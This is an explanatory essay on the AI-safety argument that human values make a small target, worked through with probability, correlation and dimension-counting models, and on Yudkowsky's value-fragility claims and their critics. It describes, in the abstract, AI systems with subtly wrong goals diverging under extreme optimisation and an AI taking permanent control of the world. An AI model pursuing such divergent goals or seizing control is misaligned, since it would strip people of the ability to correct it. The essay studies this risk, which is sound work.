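# How many independent dimensions human values have, and how small a target they make for AI

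## What the small-target argument claims

The small-target argument comes from AI safety, the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how to prevent it. People care about many things, including staying alive, being happy, deciding for themselves, knowing the truth, and having friends. An AI system powerful enough to remake much of the world would need a goal that gets all of these roughly right, because the world could lose whatever the goal left out. According to the argument, only a small share of possible goals would do this, and that share shrinks exponentially with the number of separate things a goal must get right.

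Some critics of the small-target argument suspect that the things people care about are connected, so that a system that gets a few of them right will get most of the others right too. Others accept that people care about many separate things but deny that anyone can infer from the target's small size how likely an AI developer is to miss it.

A few terms make the argument exact. A *value dimension* is one respect in which a goal can match or miss what people care about. The *tolerance* on a dimension is how far a goal may be off there and still be acceptable. The *target volume* is the share of possible goals that are acceptable, under a stated way of drawing goals. The argument then runs:

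1. Possible goals vary along k value dimensions.
2. A goal is acceptable only if it falls within tolerance on every one of them.
3. The dimensions are independent: knowing how a goal fares on one gives no clue to how it fares on another.
4. So if a share p of goals falls within tolerance on each dimension, the share that falls within tolerance on all of them is p multiplied by itself k times, or p^k.

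If the shares differ between dimensions, the overall share is their product rather than p^k. The next step in the argument is to infer from the overall share that an AI system will almost certainly end up with an unacceptable goal unless something steers it towards the acceptable ones.

*Counting Arguments and AI*, by the blogger Gyges, collects statements of this kind from Eliezer Yudkowsky and people who share his outlook. Yudkowsky writes about AI risk and argued in a 2009 essay that value is fragile. In one statement, he considers all the minds that a trillion bits could specify, which gives any generalisation about minds two to the power of a trillion chances to fail. Another is a warning against a superintelligence with "a randomly generated utility function". A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them.

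### Multiplying the shares

If one goal in ten falls within tolerance on any given dimension (p = 0.1), one goal in a hundred passes with two dimensions and one in 10 billion with ten. If the requirement is looser and nine goals in ten pass on each dimension, ten dimensions leave 35% of all goals acceptable, which is not a small target. It then takes a hundred dimensions to reduce the share to about 0.003%, or one in 38,000.

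| Share within tolerance on each dimension (p) | Acceptable share, 10 dimensions | Acceptable share, 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10^100 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,024 | about 1 in 10^30 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |

The size of the target depends on p as much as on k. The share is p^k, so doubling the number of dimensions has the same effect as squaring p. A single dimension at p = 0.1 shrinks the target as much as about 22 dimensions at p = 0.9. So even if human values have a hundred dimensions, we can't tell how small the target is without knowing p. If each dimension is a scale from 0 to 1, with goals spread evenly along it, then a tolerance of 0.05 either side of the ideal gives p = 0.1, provided the ideal is at least 0.05 from either end of the scale. Halving that tolerance on ten dimensions shrinks the target by a factor of 1,024 without adding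 any dimensions.

Premise 3 also matters, because the product is too small if goals that do well on one dimension tend to do well on the others.

A less crude version of the argument scores a goal by degree instead of pass or fail. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) examines how good the long-run future is likely to be if humanity survives. It suggests that the future's value may behave like a product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, so a world of happy, free clones could fall far short of the ideal because it lacks diversity. In the paper's toy model, each factor is a random number between 0 and 1. The expected average of the factors is one half however many there are, but their expected product halves with each factor added. With five factors, the mean value is about 0.03, three-quarters of futures score below 0.034, and only one in a thousand scores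 above 0.48.

The five-factor model has no sharp tolerance on any single factor. In it, about one future in 1,300 is worth at least half of the maximum. If every factor instead had to reach 0.87 by itself (the level at which five equal factors multiply to one half), only about one in 27,500 would pass. Letting strength on one factor make up for weakness on another therefore makes the target about twenty times larger, but premise 2 rules out such trade-offs.

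### From volume to bits

Logarithms make shares like one in 10^100 easier to think about. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring how small a target a process has hit by finding the share of all outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, and taking the base-2 logarithm of its reciprocal. The result is in bits, and each bit corresponds to halving the space of outcomes once. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) considers an agent that achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good, so the agent has done 2 bits of optimisation.

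In the small-target argument, picking out the target takes −log₂(p^k) bits of information, which equals k times −log₂ p. At p = 0.1, each dimension adds 3.32 bits, so ten dimensions take about 33 bits and a hundred take about 332. Going from ten dimensions to a hundred makes the target smaller by a factor of 10^90 but increases the information required only tenfold. Even 332 bits is a small amount, about what a computer uses to store 42 characters of plain text.

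How reassuring this is depends on whether training gives a signal on each dimension or only on the whole. A thief may need 10 billion tries to open a lock with ten dials of ten digits each if it responds only to the full combination, but at most a hundred if each dial clicks at the right digit. *My decomposition of the alignment problem* makes the general point that when a problem splits into independent subproblems, the degrees of freedom to search through add up instead of multiplying. So a long list of separate requirements is easy to satisfy where training gives an accurate signal on each, and very hard where the only signal is on the whole. If training gives no signal at all on a dimension, it supplies none of the bits that dimension needs, however few they are.

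Processes that aim at tiny targets often hit them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a companion essay to *No Easy Eutopia*, warns against assuming that nobody will reach a target just because it is narrow. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, and a tiny fraction of possible genomes code for working wings, yet aeroplanes and birds are common. Gyges similarly objects that nobody draws minds at random. The nearest thing to a random draw in modern AI is an untrained neural network, which outputs noise or nothing. Developers train their models on human data and start from earlier systems.

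This is a good objection to the forecast, but it doesn't affect the product rule. Engineers knew what flight was and could see when a machine crashed. AI developers may or may not be able to tell as easily when a system's goal is wrong on any dimension that matters. To have an even chance of getting all of a hundred independent dimensions right, they would need training to succeed on each one about 99.3% of the time.

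### Why a volume needs a measure

The discussion so far assumes that "the share of goals" means something. We can count the goals in a finite list, but there are infinitely many when goals vary continuously. A share then exists only relative to a *measure*, a rule that assigns a probability to each region of the space of goals.

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed in 1889 how much the choice matters. He considered an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and asked how likely a random chord of the circle (a straight line between two points on it) is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

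One way is to pick two random points on the rim and join them. With one corner of the triangle on the first point, the chord is longer than the side only if the second point lands on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the rim, so the answer is 1/3. Another way is to pick a random radius and a random point along it, then draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. This chord is longer than the side if the point lies in the inner half of the radius, so the answer is 1/2. A third way is to pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has it as its midpoint. This chord is longer than the side if the point falls within a circle with the same center and half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

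All three answers are correctly derived, because the probability depends on the procedure that makes the chords, and each procedure spreads its choices evenly over something different. The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in 1973 that the answer should not depend on the size or position of the circle, and that only 1/2 meets this requirement. Alon Drory replied in 2015 that the same requirement can yield any of the three answers, depending on whether one imagines throwing straws, throwing darts or spinning a pointer.

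AI goals raise the same difficulty. One could spread probability evenly over the outcomes a goal favours or over sentences that describe goals, or one could spread it over computer programs that score outcomes, giving shorter programs more weight. Each choice gives the acceptable goals a different volume, and not knowing what future systems will be like gives no reason to prefer one choice over another. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) bases much of its critique on this difficulty.

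Defenders of the argument reply that even if there is no single correct measure over goals, human-friendly goals get a tiny share under almost any measure not built around human values. Giving them a large share would require writing a lot of very specific information into the measure. For example, if one draws scoring programs at random, favouring short ones, the chance of getting any particular elaborate goal is tiny, whichever programming language one uses.

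Critics reply that "almost any measure" is itself a count of measures, so it has no meaning until someone specifies a measure over measures. They would rather study the process that produces the systems. Of all the DNA sequences that would yield an animal at least as clever as a mouse, quite possibly very few would produce legs, and most would produce blobs of nervous tissue. Clever animals with legs are common anyway, because natural selection favours legs. Nobody yet knows how hard it is to set up a training process that similarly favours leaving humans unharmed. These critics can still accept a count as some evidence, though weaker evidence the less it reflects how training works.

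The answer is logically right, but a more modest version of the reply still holds. A measure that carries no information about human values will not favour them, and for practical purposes that is the point the defenders need. But the measure that training imposes may carry such information, since developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing. In the product rule, this means training may raise p. If it raises p from 0.1 to 0.9 on each of ten dimensions, the acceptable share goes from one in 10 billion to 35%. Experiments are needed to find out how far training raises p, and on which dimensions.

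Moorhouse and MacAskill state their measure, so it is clear what they are estimating, even if one disputes the estimates. They weight futures by how likely each would be if humanity survived and people made no more serious effort than today to bring about the very best outcomes. They call a moral view's target narrow if futures with most of the achievable value have less than about a 1% chance on that distribution.

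### Goals, behaviours and weights

People who argue about the size of the target often have different spaces in mind. *Goal space* contains the things a system might be trying to bring about. *Behaviour space* contains the possible mappings from inputs to outputs, each of which specifies what a system would do in every situation it might meet. *Weight space* contains the possible settings of a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has many billions of weights.

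Spreading probability evenly over a network's weights does not spread it evenly over the network's possible behaviours. For example, suppose a toy network has two weights, each between 0 and 1, and multiplies its input by their product. If its behaviour is acceptable when it multiplies by more than one half, then an even spread over the possible multipliers makes half of them acceptable. An even spread over the weights makes only about 15% of settings acceptable, because most pairs of numbers between 0 and 1 have a small product.

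The gap is far larger in real networks. Belrose and Pope discuss a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, which makes about 10^430,100,828 possible ways to assign a sum to every pair. Nearly all the assignments that fit the 992 examples are wrong nearly everywhere else, yet the trained network correctly answered problems it had not seen. Treating every behaviour as equally likely would therefore have been a very poor way to predict the result of training. One proposed reason is that some behaviours correspond to vastly more settings of the weights than others, so even weights chosen at random would produce some behaviours far more often. Training also differs from random choice because it starts from one setting of the weights and adjusts it step by step.

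The connection between behaviours and goals is looser still. Two systems with different goals can act identically in every situation their developers test and behave differently only later. Researchers also disagree about whether goals are separate things to count at all. One view is that an AI system has something like a slot that holds its goal, with general machinery for pursuing whatever the slot contains. If so, drawing goals at random is at least a coherent idea. Belrose and Pope argue instead that a system learns many habits, each triggered by its own circumstances, and that observers apply the label "goal" when the habits form a pattern. If they are right, goal space has no measure of its own, and the share of acceptable goals depends entirely on which behaviours training tends to produce.

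## How correlation and tolerance change the number of requirements

The formula p^k holds only if the value dimensions are independent. Surveys of people and experiments on fine-tuned language models give some reason to doubt this. If values are correlated, the target is usually larger than p^k. How much larger depends on whether a goal needs at least a minimum amount of each value or a specific amount, and on how exact that amount has to be.

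We can work this out by giving each goal a score on every dimension. We assume the scores on each dimension follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Nobody has shown that AI goals follow normal curves, but the assumption makes the calculation easy. The standard deviation measures spread, and its square is the variance. About 68% of draws from a normal curve lie within one standard deviation of the average. The correlation between scores on two dimensions is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always equal.

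### At least this much

A *one-sided requirement* sets a minimum. Suppose each goal has k scores, every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, and a goal is acceptable if all its scores are above average.

An easy way to build such scores is to make k + 1 independent draws from the same normal curve and subtract one of them, the baseline, from each of the other k. Dividing the results by √2 brings their standard deviation back to 1. Half of each score's variance then comes from the baseline, which all the scores share, so the correlation between any two of them is 0.5.

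All k scores are above zero exactly when the baseline is the smallest of the k + 1 draws. Each draw is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance is 1/(k + 1). With ten scores, that is one in 11, compared with one in 1,024 if the scores were independent. With a hundred, it is one in 101, compared with about one in 10^30. A hundred requirements therefore amount to 6.7 bits, instead of the 100 bits they would amount to if they were independent.

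The chance of meeting every requirement no longer shrinks exponentially, because each requirement a goal meets is evidence that it will meet the next. A goal that has met ten requirements has an 11/12 chance of meeting an eleventh (1/12 divided by 1/11), and a goal that has met a hundred has a 101/102 chance of meeting one more. If the scores were independent, the chance would stay at one half however many the goal had already met.

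The same fraction appears in models of loan defaults. *Portfolio-Size Constraints on Default Correlation* (Palaisti, 2026) models borrowers whose fortunes depend partly on a common factor, such as the economy, and partly on their own luck. If each borrower has a 50% chance of defaulting and the correlation is 0.5, the chance that all n default is 1/(n + 1). Once the common factor is known, every borrower has the same chance q of defaulting. Before it is known, q is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the chance that all n default is the average of q^n over that range, which is 1/(n + 1).

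The rate of decline depends on the correlation, ρ. *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex* (Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo, 2020) proves that, when k is large, the chance that all k scores are above average falls as k^(1 − 1/ρ), up to logarithmic factors. Ten times as many requirements therefore make the target about 1,000 times smaller at a correlation of 0.25, about 10 times smaller at 0.5, and only about 1.3 times smaller at 0.9.

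A stricter minimum makes the target smaller, but Palaisti shows that the target still shrinks as a power of k rather than exponentially. For example, if all ten scores have to be in the top tenth and the correlation is 0.5, about one goal in 620 passes. If the scores were independent, one in 10 billion would pass.

Real correlations won't all be equal, and some may be negative. With two scores, the chance that both are above average is one third at a correlation of 0.5, one quarter at 0 and one sixth at −0.5. With three scores, each correlated at −0.5 with the other two, the chance that all are above average is zero, because such scores always add up to zero. So if goals that do better on one value tend to do worse on another, the target can be smaller than it would be if the values were independent.

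For a mixture of correlations, *On the Approximability of Boolean Max-k-CSP* (2026) ties the gain over independence to the smallest variance that a weighted average of the scores can have. This minimum is 0.1 for ten independent scores. It rises to 0.55 for ten scores correlated at 0.5, because averaging can't cancel what the scores have in common. The larger the minimum, the more the correlations enlarge the target.

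### Within this band

Some things are bad in excess. People want some solitude but not isolation, and a goal that puts too much weight on safety may leave too little room for freedom. A *two-sided requirement* sets both a minimum and a maximum for a score. According to Heylighen (2026) in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Ross Ashby similarly saw achieving a goal as keeping many connected variables within desirable limits.

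Suppose the target for each score is the average, and the score must lie within half a standard deviation of it. A single score does so 38% of the time. If the scores are independent, the chance that ten scores all do so is about 0.00007, and for a hundred scores it is about 2 in 10^42.

If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.9, each score is the sum of a common part with a standard deviation of 0.95 and its own *residual* with a standard deviation of 0.32. (The variances are 0.9 and 0.1, which add up to 1.) The scores are most likely to all pass when the common part is exactly on target, because then only the residuals can cause a miss. The tolerance of 0.5 is 1.58 times the residual's standard deviation, and a normally distributed residual stays within that range 88.6% of the time. The residuals are independent, so the chance that all ten scores pass is at most 0.886^10, or about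 0.30. For a hundred scores, it is at most about 0.000006.

Those are upper limits, because the common part is rarely exactly on target. Averaging over its possible values gives a share of about 0.048 for ten scores and 0.0000003 for a hundred. These shares are much larger than they would be if the scores were independent, but they still shrink exponentially, because a goal's chance of meeting the next requirement is never more than 88.6%, however many it has already met.

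Correlation does less here than in the one-sided case because the common part can't make up for a bad residual. With a minimum, a very high common part carries all the scores over the line, however unlucky some of the residuals are. With a band, a very high common part pushes the scores out of the top. Comparing the two kinds of requirement at the same correlation makes the difference plain:

| Requirement on each score | Correlation | All 10 pass | All 100 pass |
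|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | 0 | 1 in 1,024 | about 1 in 10^30 |
| Above average | 0.5 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 101 |
| Above average | 0.9 | 31% | 20% |
| Within half a standard deviation | 0 | 0.007% | 2 in 10^42 |
| Within half a standard deviation | 0.9 | 4.8% | 0.00003% |
| Within half a standard deviation | 0.99 | 27% | 20% |

At a correlation of 0.99, the residual's standard deviation is 0.1, a fifth of the tolerance. A score then almost never falls outside the tolerance because of its residual alone, and going from ten requirements to a hundred only slightly lowers the chance of meeting them all.

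The example also assumes that every band is centred on the average, in which case correlation can't make the share of goals that pass smaller than the independent product. But what people want may lie away from the average, and then correlation can raise or lower the share, depending on whether it makes goals near the target more or less common. Suppose the ideal is one standard deviation above average on one dimension and one below on another, again with a tolerance of half a standard deviation. If the scores are independent, 5.8% of goals pass. If their correlation is 0.9, fewer than 1.3% do, because the two scores would have to differ by at least 1 and their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.45.

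### Counting directions instead of values

If two scores each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, a chart of them shows a long, thin cloud of points along the diagonal. The standard deviation is 1.38 along the diagonal and 0.32 across it. These two directions are uncorrelated, and if the scores are jointly normal, they are also independent. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, does the same for any number of correlated scores, replacing them with an equal number of uncorrelated directions, each with its own spread.

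The product rule applies again, with directions in place of values. The share of acceptable goals is roughly the tolerance divided by the spread, multiplied across the independent directions whose spread exceeds the tolerance. The number of such directions is the *effective dimension*. If goals have spreads of 10, 5 and 0.1 along three directions and the tolerance is 1 on each, the share is about 1/10 × 1/5, or one in 50. The effective dimension is two, because goals hardly vary along the third direction and nearly all of them are within the tolerance there.

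The rule has a more careful form in geometry. Allard (2025), in *Metric Entropy and Minimax Risk of Ellipsoids*, studies how many balls of a given radius are needed to cover an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere that may have any number of axes. The radius corresponds to the tolerance, and the half-length of each axis corresponds to the spread. When the tolerance is small, the logarithm of the number of balls is close to the sum of log(spread/tolerance) over the axes longer than the tolerance. If one ball is the target, its share is about one over the number of balls, which gives the product above. *Metric Entropy of Analytic Function Classes via Ellipsoidal Methods* (2024) illustrates why short axes can be ignored. Discs that are wide enough compared with a flat ellipse's short axis can cover it in a single row along the long axis, so a two-dimensional problem becomes one-dimensional.

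The effective dimension therefore depends on the tolerance, and a tight tolerance can undo most of the benefit of correlation. Suppose ten scores are correlated at 0.5 and each must be within 0.1 of the average. All ten directions have a spread well above 0.1, so all ten count toward the effective dimension. About one goal in 10 billion passes, compared with one in 97 billion if the scores were independent. The correlation makes passing only about ten times as likely, whereas under the one-sided requirement it raised the chance from one in 1,024 to one in 11.

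The rule's cut-off is crude, as the two-sided example with a correlation of 0.9 shows. The residuals there have a spread of 0.32 and the tolerance is 0.5, so under the rule only the common direction counts and extra scores should rule out no more goals. But each extra score rules out at least 11% of the remaining goals. A direction stops mattering only when its spread is well below the tolerance. If the spread is half the tolerance, 95.4% of goals pass on that direction, but fewer than 1% pass on all of a hundred such directions. If the spread is a third of the tolerance, 76% pass on all hundred.

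The cut-off is sharp when the requirement concerns average error rather than a hard limit. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculate, in *On the Gaussian-Quadratic Rate-Distortion Function for Vector Sources with Individual Distortion Constraints*, how many bits it takes to describe a list of equally correlated scores when the mean squared error on each must not exceed a set amount. If that amount is 0.25, a typical error of half a standard deviation, independent scores take 1 bit each. At a correlation of 0.6, a long list takes 0.34 bits per score, so the total still grows in proportion to the length of the list. At 0.9, the number of bits per score falls towards zero as the list gets longer, because the residual variance of 0.1 is below the permitted 0.25 and one number for the common part describes every score well enough.

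So a correlation of 0.9 and a tolerance of half a standard deviation can lead to opposite conclusions about long lists, depending on what counts as a failure. Even when the common part is exactly right, about one score in nine misses by more than half a standard deviation. Those misses are acceptable if only the average matters, but not if every score must pass. The small-target argument's second premise requires every score to pass, so someone who uses correlation to answer the argument needs either residuals far smaller than the tolerance or a reason to think that a few moderate misses would be tolerable.

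### Why the participation ratio is a different number

Researchers often use the *participation ratio* to report how many dimensions their data have. To calculate it, they add up the variances along the data's uncorrelated directions, square the total, and divide by the sum of the squared variances. If n directions have equal variance and the others have none, the result is n. If the variance along one of them shrinks a little, the result falls slightly below n, which is why *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) calls this measure "softer" than counting the directions that vary at all.

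For ten scores correlated at 0.5, the variance is 5.5 along one direction and 0.5 along each of the other nine. The variances add up to 10 and the squared variances to 32.5, so the participation ratio is 10²/32.5, or about 3.1. The calculation doesn't use a tolerance, so the ratio stays the same however close a goal has to be. If it has to be within 0.1 on every direction, all ten directions matter, while a tolerance of 1 reduces the effective dimension to one.

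The participation ratio can also stay almost the same while the target shrinks to almost nothing. At a correlation of 0.9, the ratio is about 1.2 for both ten and a hundred scores, because the common direction accounts for nearly all the variance in both cases. But going from ten to a hundred two-sided requirements cuts the share of acceptable goals from 4.8% to 0.00003%. The target shrinks because of the small residual variances, which the participation ratio gives little weight.

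Other formulas give different counts for the same data. The *effective rank* is based on the entropy of the variances, a measure of how evenly they are distributed. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes that it is more sensitive than the participation ratio to a long tail of small variances. For ten scores correlated at 0.5, the effective rank is 5.3. Geneticists who run many correlated tests on one gene also need to estimate how many independent tests these amount to. Two of the formulas in *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* would give 7.75 and 6 for the same ten scores. Each of these numbers is a valid summary of the variances for a different purpose, but using any of them as k in p^k would be a mistake.

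Anyone who claims to have found the number of value dimensions should therefore be able to answer three questions. The first is what variation they measured. People's survey answers may vary along only a few directions because people agree about the rest, but an AI system's goals could still vary along those other directions. The count can also ignore how much the answers vary. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compares the answers of 12,442 survey respondents with answers that language models gave in their place, and rescales each of the 15 items to the same variance before calculating the participation ratio. This is sensible for comparing patterns of answers, but a group that nearly agrees can then get the same ratio as one that is deeply divided.

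Spreads and correlations both depend on the distribution the goals are drawn from. Two values might be closely correlated across models trained on human text but uncorrelated across randomly drawn scoring programs. The number of requirements also depends on how large the spread is relative to the tolerance, and on whether that tolerance is a minimum, a band or a limit on average error. *A scale-dependent notion of effective dimension* (2020) shows how the number of dimensions depends on precision in statistical models. The threshold for counting a direction falls as the number of observations grows, so the same model can gain dimensions when there is more data to tell its settings apart. For human values, the tolerance depends on how bad it would be to get each one slightly wrong.

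## Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, and the replies

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* is the best-known argument that getting a single value wrong could cost nearly everything.

The essay's main claim is that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped in detail by human morality and by the standards people use to judge and improve that morality. Yudkowsky would still welcome a very unfamiliar future, and he thinks success would look like a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand. If human morality doesn't shape the future, he expects something dull and pointless, such as a universe full of paperclips.

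Yudkowsky describes minds that share nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over, might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that wanted the feelings people enjoy, but didn't care whether they were about anything real, might feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A mind that valued everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he says he isn't sure such a mind is possible.

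From these cases he concludes that value has more than one dimension whose loss alone would make the future worthless, though he adds that not every loss would do so. This is much weaker than the small-target argument's demand for success on every dimension. Suppose people have a hundred values but only three of them are fatal to lose. If a goal has an independent one-in-ten chance of getting each of those three right, one goal in a thousand avoids disaster. That is a small share, but far larger than the one in 10^100 that a hundred fatal dimensions would leave. Errors on the other 97 values make the future worse without making it worthless. He doesn't say in the essay how many values are fatal to lose.

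Yudkowsky only sketches a defence of the claim, because he says a full one would mean revisiting three-quarters of his blog posts. He expects some readers to object that any capable mind will have something like boredom, because trying new things is useful. A gold-mining robot, for instance, has to look for new seams. He answers that most goal-directed agents would explore only while it helped them reach their goals, and would then repeat the best thing they had found. Humans want novelty for its own sake, so they would still want it when there was nothing useful left to discover.

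### Many parts without a common core

Arbital's *Complexity of value*, a page in an online reference work on AI alignment, sets out the wider theory. It starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people in many cultures value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. The page argues that these don't reduce to one another, so freedom, for example, isn't valuable merely as a means to happiness. An AI that wanted happiness might promote freedom if it had little power, but with a great deal of power it would have better ways to produce happiness, such as making huge numbers of brains and setting each to maximum happiness. Freedom and happiness go together among the options people ordinarily have, but they may not among all the options open to a very powerful system. Correlations between values in everyday life may therefore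 do little to enlarge the target.

Arbital contrasts values with the search for truth. Natural selection shaped human brains to answer questions such as where to find fruit and which snakes are poisonous. Humans later used the same brains to work out general relativity, because a few principles, such as preferring simple hypotheses that fit the evidence, work for nearly every factual question. According to Arbital, value has no such small set of principles but many independent "gears", so an AI that behaves well on three kinds of moral problem may still fail on a fourth.

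Arbital illustrates this with a human trying to explain to an AI what kind of happiness is worth having. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After the human explains why that is wrong, the AI suggests a brain with a wire in its pleasure center, and then a person living in a simulation. The human says that relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Every answer adds something that the AI couldn't have worked out from the earlier answers.

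Arbital also argues that we shouldn't expect to reduce values to a simple principle, because most data can't be compressed. It says that fewer than one in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes. (The real share is far smaller, about one in 10^24, since each byte saved divides it by 256.) But these odds are for strings drawn uniformly at random, and human values came from evolution and culture, so someone would have to show that similar odds apply to them.

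A simple aim can also produce a long list of parts. One chess computer scored positions with a function of about 8,000 parts, yet a programmer who knew only that the goal was to win at chess could build a replacement that played as well. Human values might similarly be thousands of devices that evolution produced because they helped people reproduce. But people care about the devices themselves, which weakens the comparison. Someone who loves their friends wouldn't accept a more efficient means of reproduction as a substitute.

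The theory combines three claims that are easy to run together:

- Human values have many parts.
- The parts are independent, so getting some right gives no help with the others.
- Each part is necessary, so getting one wrong ruins the result.

Any of these claims can hold without the others. A large choir has many singers, and their mistakes may be largely independent, but the concert survives a few wrong notes. The links of a chain are all needed, but if they come from the same batch of steel, they may well all be sound or all be faulty. The product rule needs all three claims, and a long description of human values would support only the first.

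### What the telephone number assumes

The best-known comparison in this debate comes from *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. *Five theses* argues that getting a goal system 90% right doesn't give 90% of the value, just as correctly dialling nine of the ten digits of Yudkowsky's phone number doesn't connect the caller to somebody 90% similar to him.

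The comparison does show that the share of the parts someone gets right can be a very bad guide to how good the result is, since a single example is enough to prove that this can happen.

But the comparison works only if values resemble phone numbers in the respects that matter. A phone number has ten digits because phone companies chose that length. The digits are nearly independent because the companies assign numbers more or less arbitrarily, and each digit is necessary and must be exactly right because the network connects a call only to the number dialled. The comparison illustrates the claim that values have many parts and assumes that the parts are independent and necessary, but it is not evidence for any of these claims. Someone who compared values to written English would reach the opposite conclusion, since people can read "telephine number" despite the wrong letter.

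The evidence that some parts are necessary has to come from examples like boredom. MIRI's version of that example weakens boredom, whereas *Value is Fragile* removes it. It describes an alien species that shares almost all human values but has a much lower setting for boredom. MIRI says such a species might devote most of its computing power to replaying one peak experience with slightly different pixel colours. This is a stronger claim than the original, because weakening a value is a smaller error than removing it, but MIRI doesn't calculate how low the setting would have to be.

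The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* uses the same phone comparison but a weaker definition of fragility. It calls value fragile if losing a small part of the rules could lead to results that most people today would find unacceptable. Such a future could still contain a good deal of value, so value could be fragile by the wiki's definition without being fragile by Yudkowsky's.

### How wrong is slightly wrong?

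In his essay *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith credits Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, with pointing out that the standard examples of value's fragility involve quite specific kinds of slight difference. They remove an entire value, such as consciousness, and leave the rest alone, which is unlike most ways of getting values slightly wrong.

If somebody described the human face from memory and forgot to mention nostrils, a picture drawn to that description would look badly wrong. A machine-learning system trained on many photographs also learns faces imperfectly, but its errors are usually spread over many features, and most of the faces it draws look like faces. If an AI learns about human flourishing from examples, its errors may be more like that system's.

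A toy calculation shows how much the kind of error can matter. Suppose an AI divides a fixed budget between ten goods. The value of the result is the product of the ten amounts, each raised to the power of one tenth, so an equal division is best. The AI instead gives one good too small a share and splits the rest evenly between the other nine.

| Share given to one good | Value kept |
|---|---|
| Half of what it should be | 98% |
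| A tenth | 87% |
| A thousandth | 55% |
| Nothing | 0% |

In this model, an AI can care a thousand times too little about one good and still achieve more than half of the possible value, but it achieves nothing if it leaves that good out. An AI that cares about all ten goods can still fail if it adds the amounts instead of multiplying them. If it then cares even very slightly more about one good than about the rest, it will spend the whole budget on that one and again achieve nothing.

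The fragility of value is how much worse the final outcome gets when something changes at the start, and it depends on what changes and what happens afterwards. Two goals can be close by one measure and far apart by another. Their written descriptions might differ by only a few bytes, they might weight the same goods almost equally, or they might agree about nearly every ordinary decision. Arbital compares written descriptions when it suggests that an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness may achieve 0% of the value rather than 95%. Its example is a definition that leaves out the need for a conscious observer. This shows what can happen when the missing 50 bytes hold a vital concept, but not what usually happens when 50 bytes are wrong.

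MIRI itself describes a way of setting goals, which it calls indirect normativity, under which small errors may matter little. The AI studies how people make decisions and works out what they would want if they knew more and understood themselves better, instead of working from a list of good things. MIRI thinks that if two projects both do this correctly, the results might be about equally good even if one project's researchers are 20% kinder. Value could therefore be fragile to changes in a list of goals but robust to differences in the character of the people who start the process. MIRI didn't claim to know how to carry out this method, though.

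If an AI takes permanent control of the world, people can never fix an error in its goal. If AI systems instead gain influence gradually and people can keep modifying or replacing them, the outcome depends on whether people correct errors faster than the systems gain power. Laws and social pressure already correct, imperfectly, companies and individuals whose aims differ from everyone else's.

### What extreme optimisation adds

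The most general argument for fragility is about how hard an AI searches for the outcome that best meets its goal. Carlsmith finds the closest thing to a formal version in writing on "extremal Goodhart", a variant of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim at it. An AI's goal may agree well with human values across familiar outcomes, but a powerful AI searches a far larger space, where the agreement may break down. The outcome that scores highest on the AI's goal might then be no better for people than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth very little to anyone.

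Carlsmith says that this argument is not airtight, and that its defenders need to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. A simple model shows why that explanation matters. Each possible outcome has a true value drawn from a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, where 0 represents a worthless future.

Suppose one AI's scores contain moderate errors everywhere, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that the scores have a correlation of 0.89 with true value. If it picks the highest-scoring outcome from a million, its pick has an expected true value of about 4.35, compared with about 4.86 for the best outcome available. That is 89% of what was possible, and the percentage stays the same however many outcomes the AI searches.

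Suppose another AI scores 999 outcomes in every thousand perfectly, but scores the remaining one with an error that has a standard deviation of 10. Its scores have a higher correlation with true value, at 0.95, and if it chooses from ten outcomes it nearly always picks the best. If it chooses from a million, about a thousand of them have these errors, and one of those gets the top score, with an expected true value of only about 0.3.

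Extreme optimisation therefore ruins some imperfect goals but not others. The danger comes from rare, large errors that an AI can find if it searches hard enough, and these may not show up in an average measure of agreement. This weakens the comparison with learned faces. A system may draw good faces most of the time, yet a search for the image it rates as most face-like could produce one no human would recognise as a face.

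The paperclip example makes it hard to tell how much optimisation is needed, because paperclips are so far from anything people want that even a mild effort to make them produces almost nothing of human value. A more informative case is an AI that tries to be helpful and honest but has slightly distorted ideas of both. It might act like a truly helpful and honest AI in almost every ordinary task, and diverge badly only when it has a great deal of power.

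### Human beings differ too

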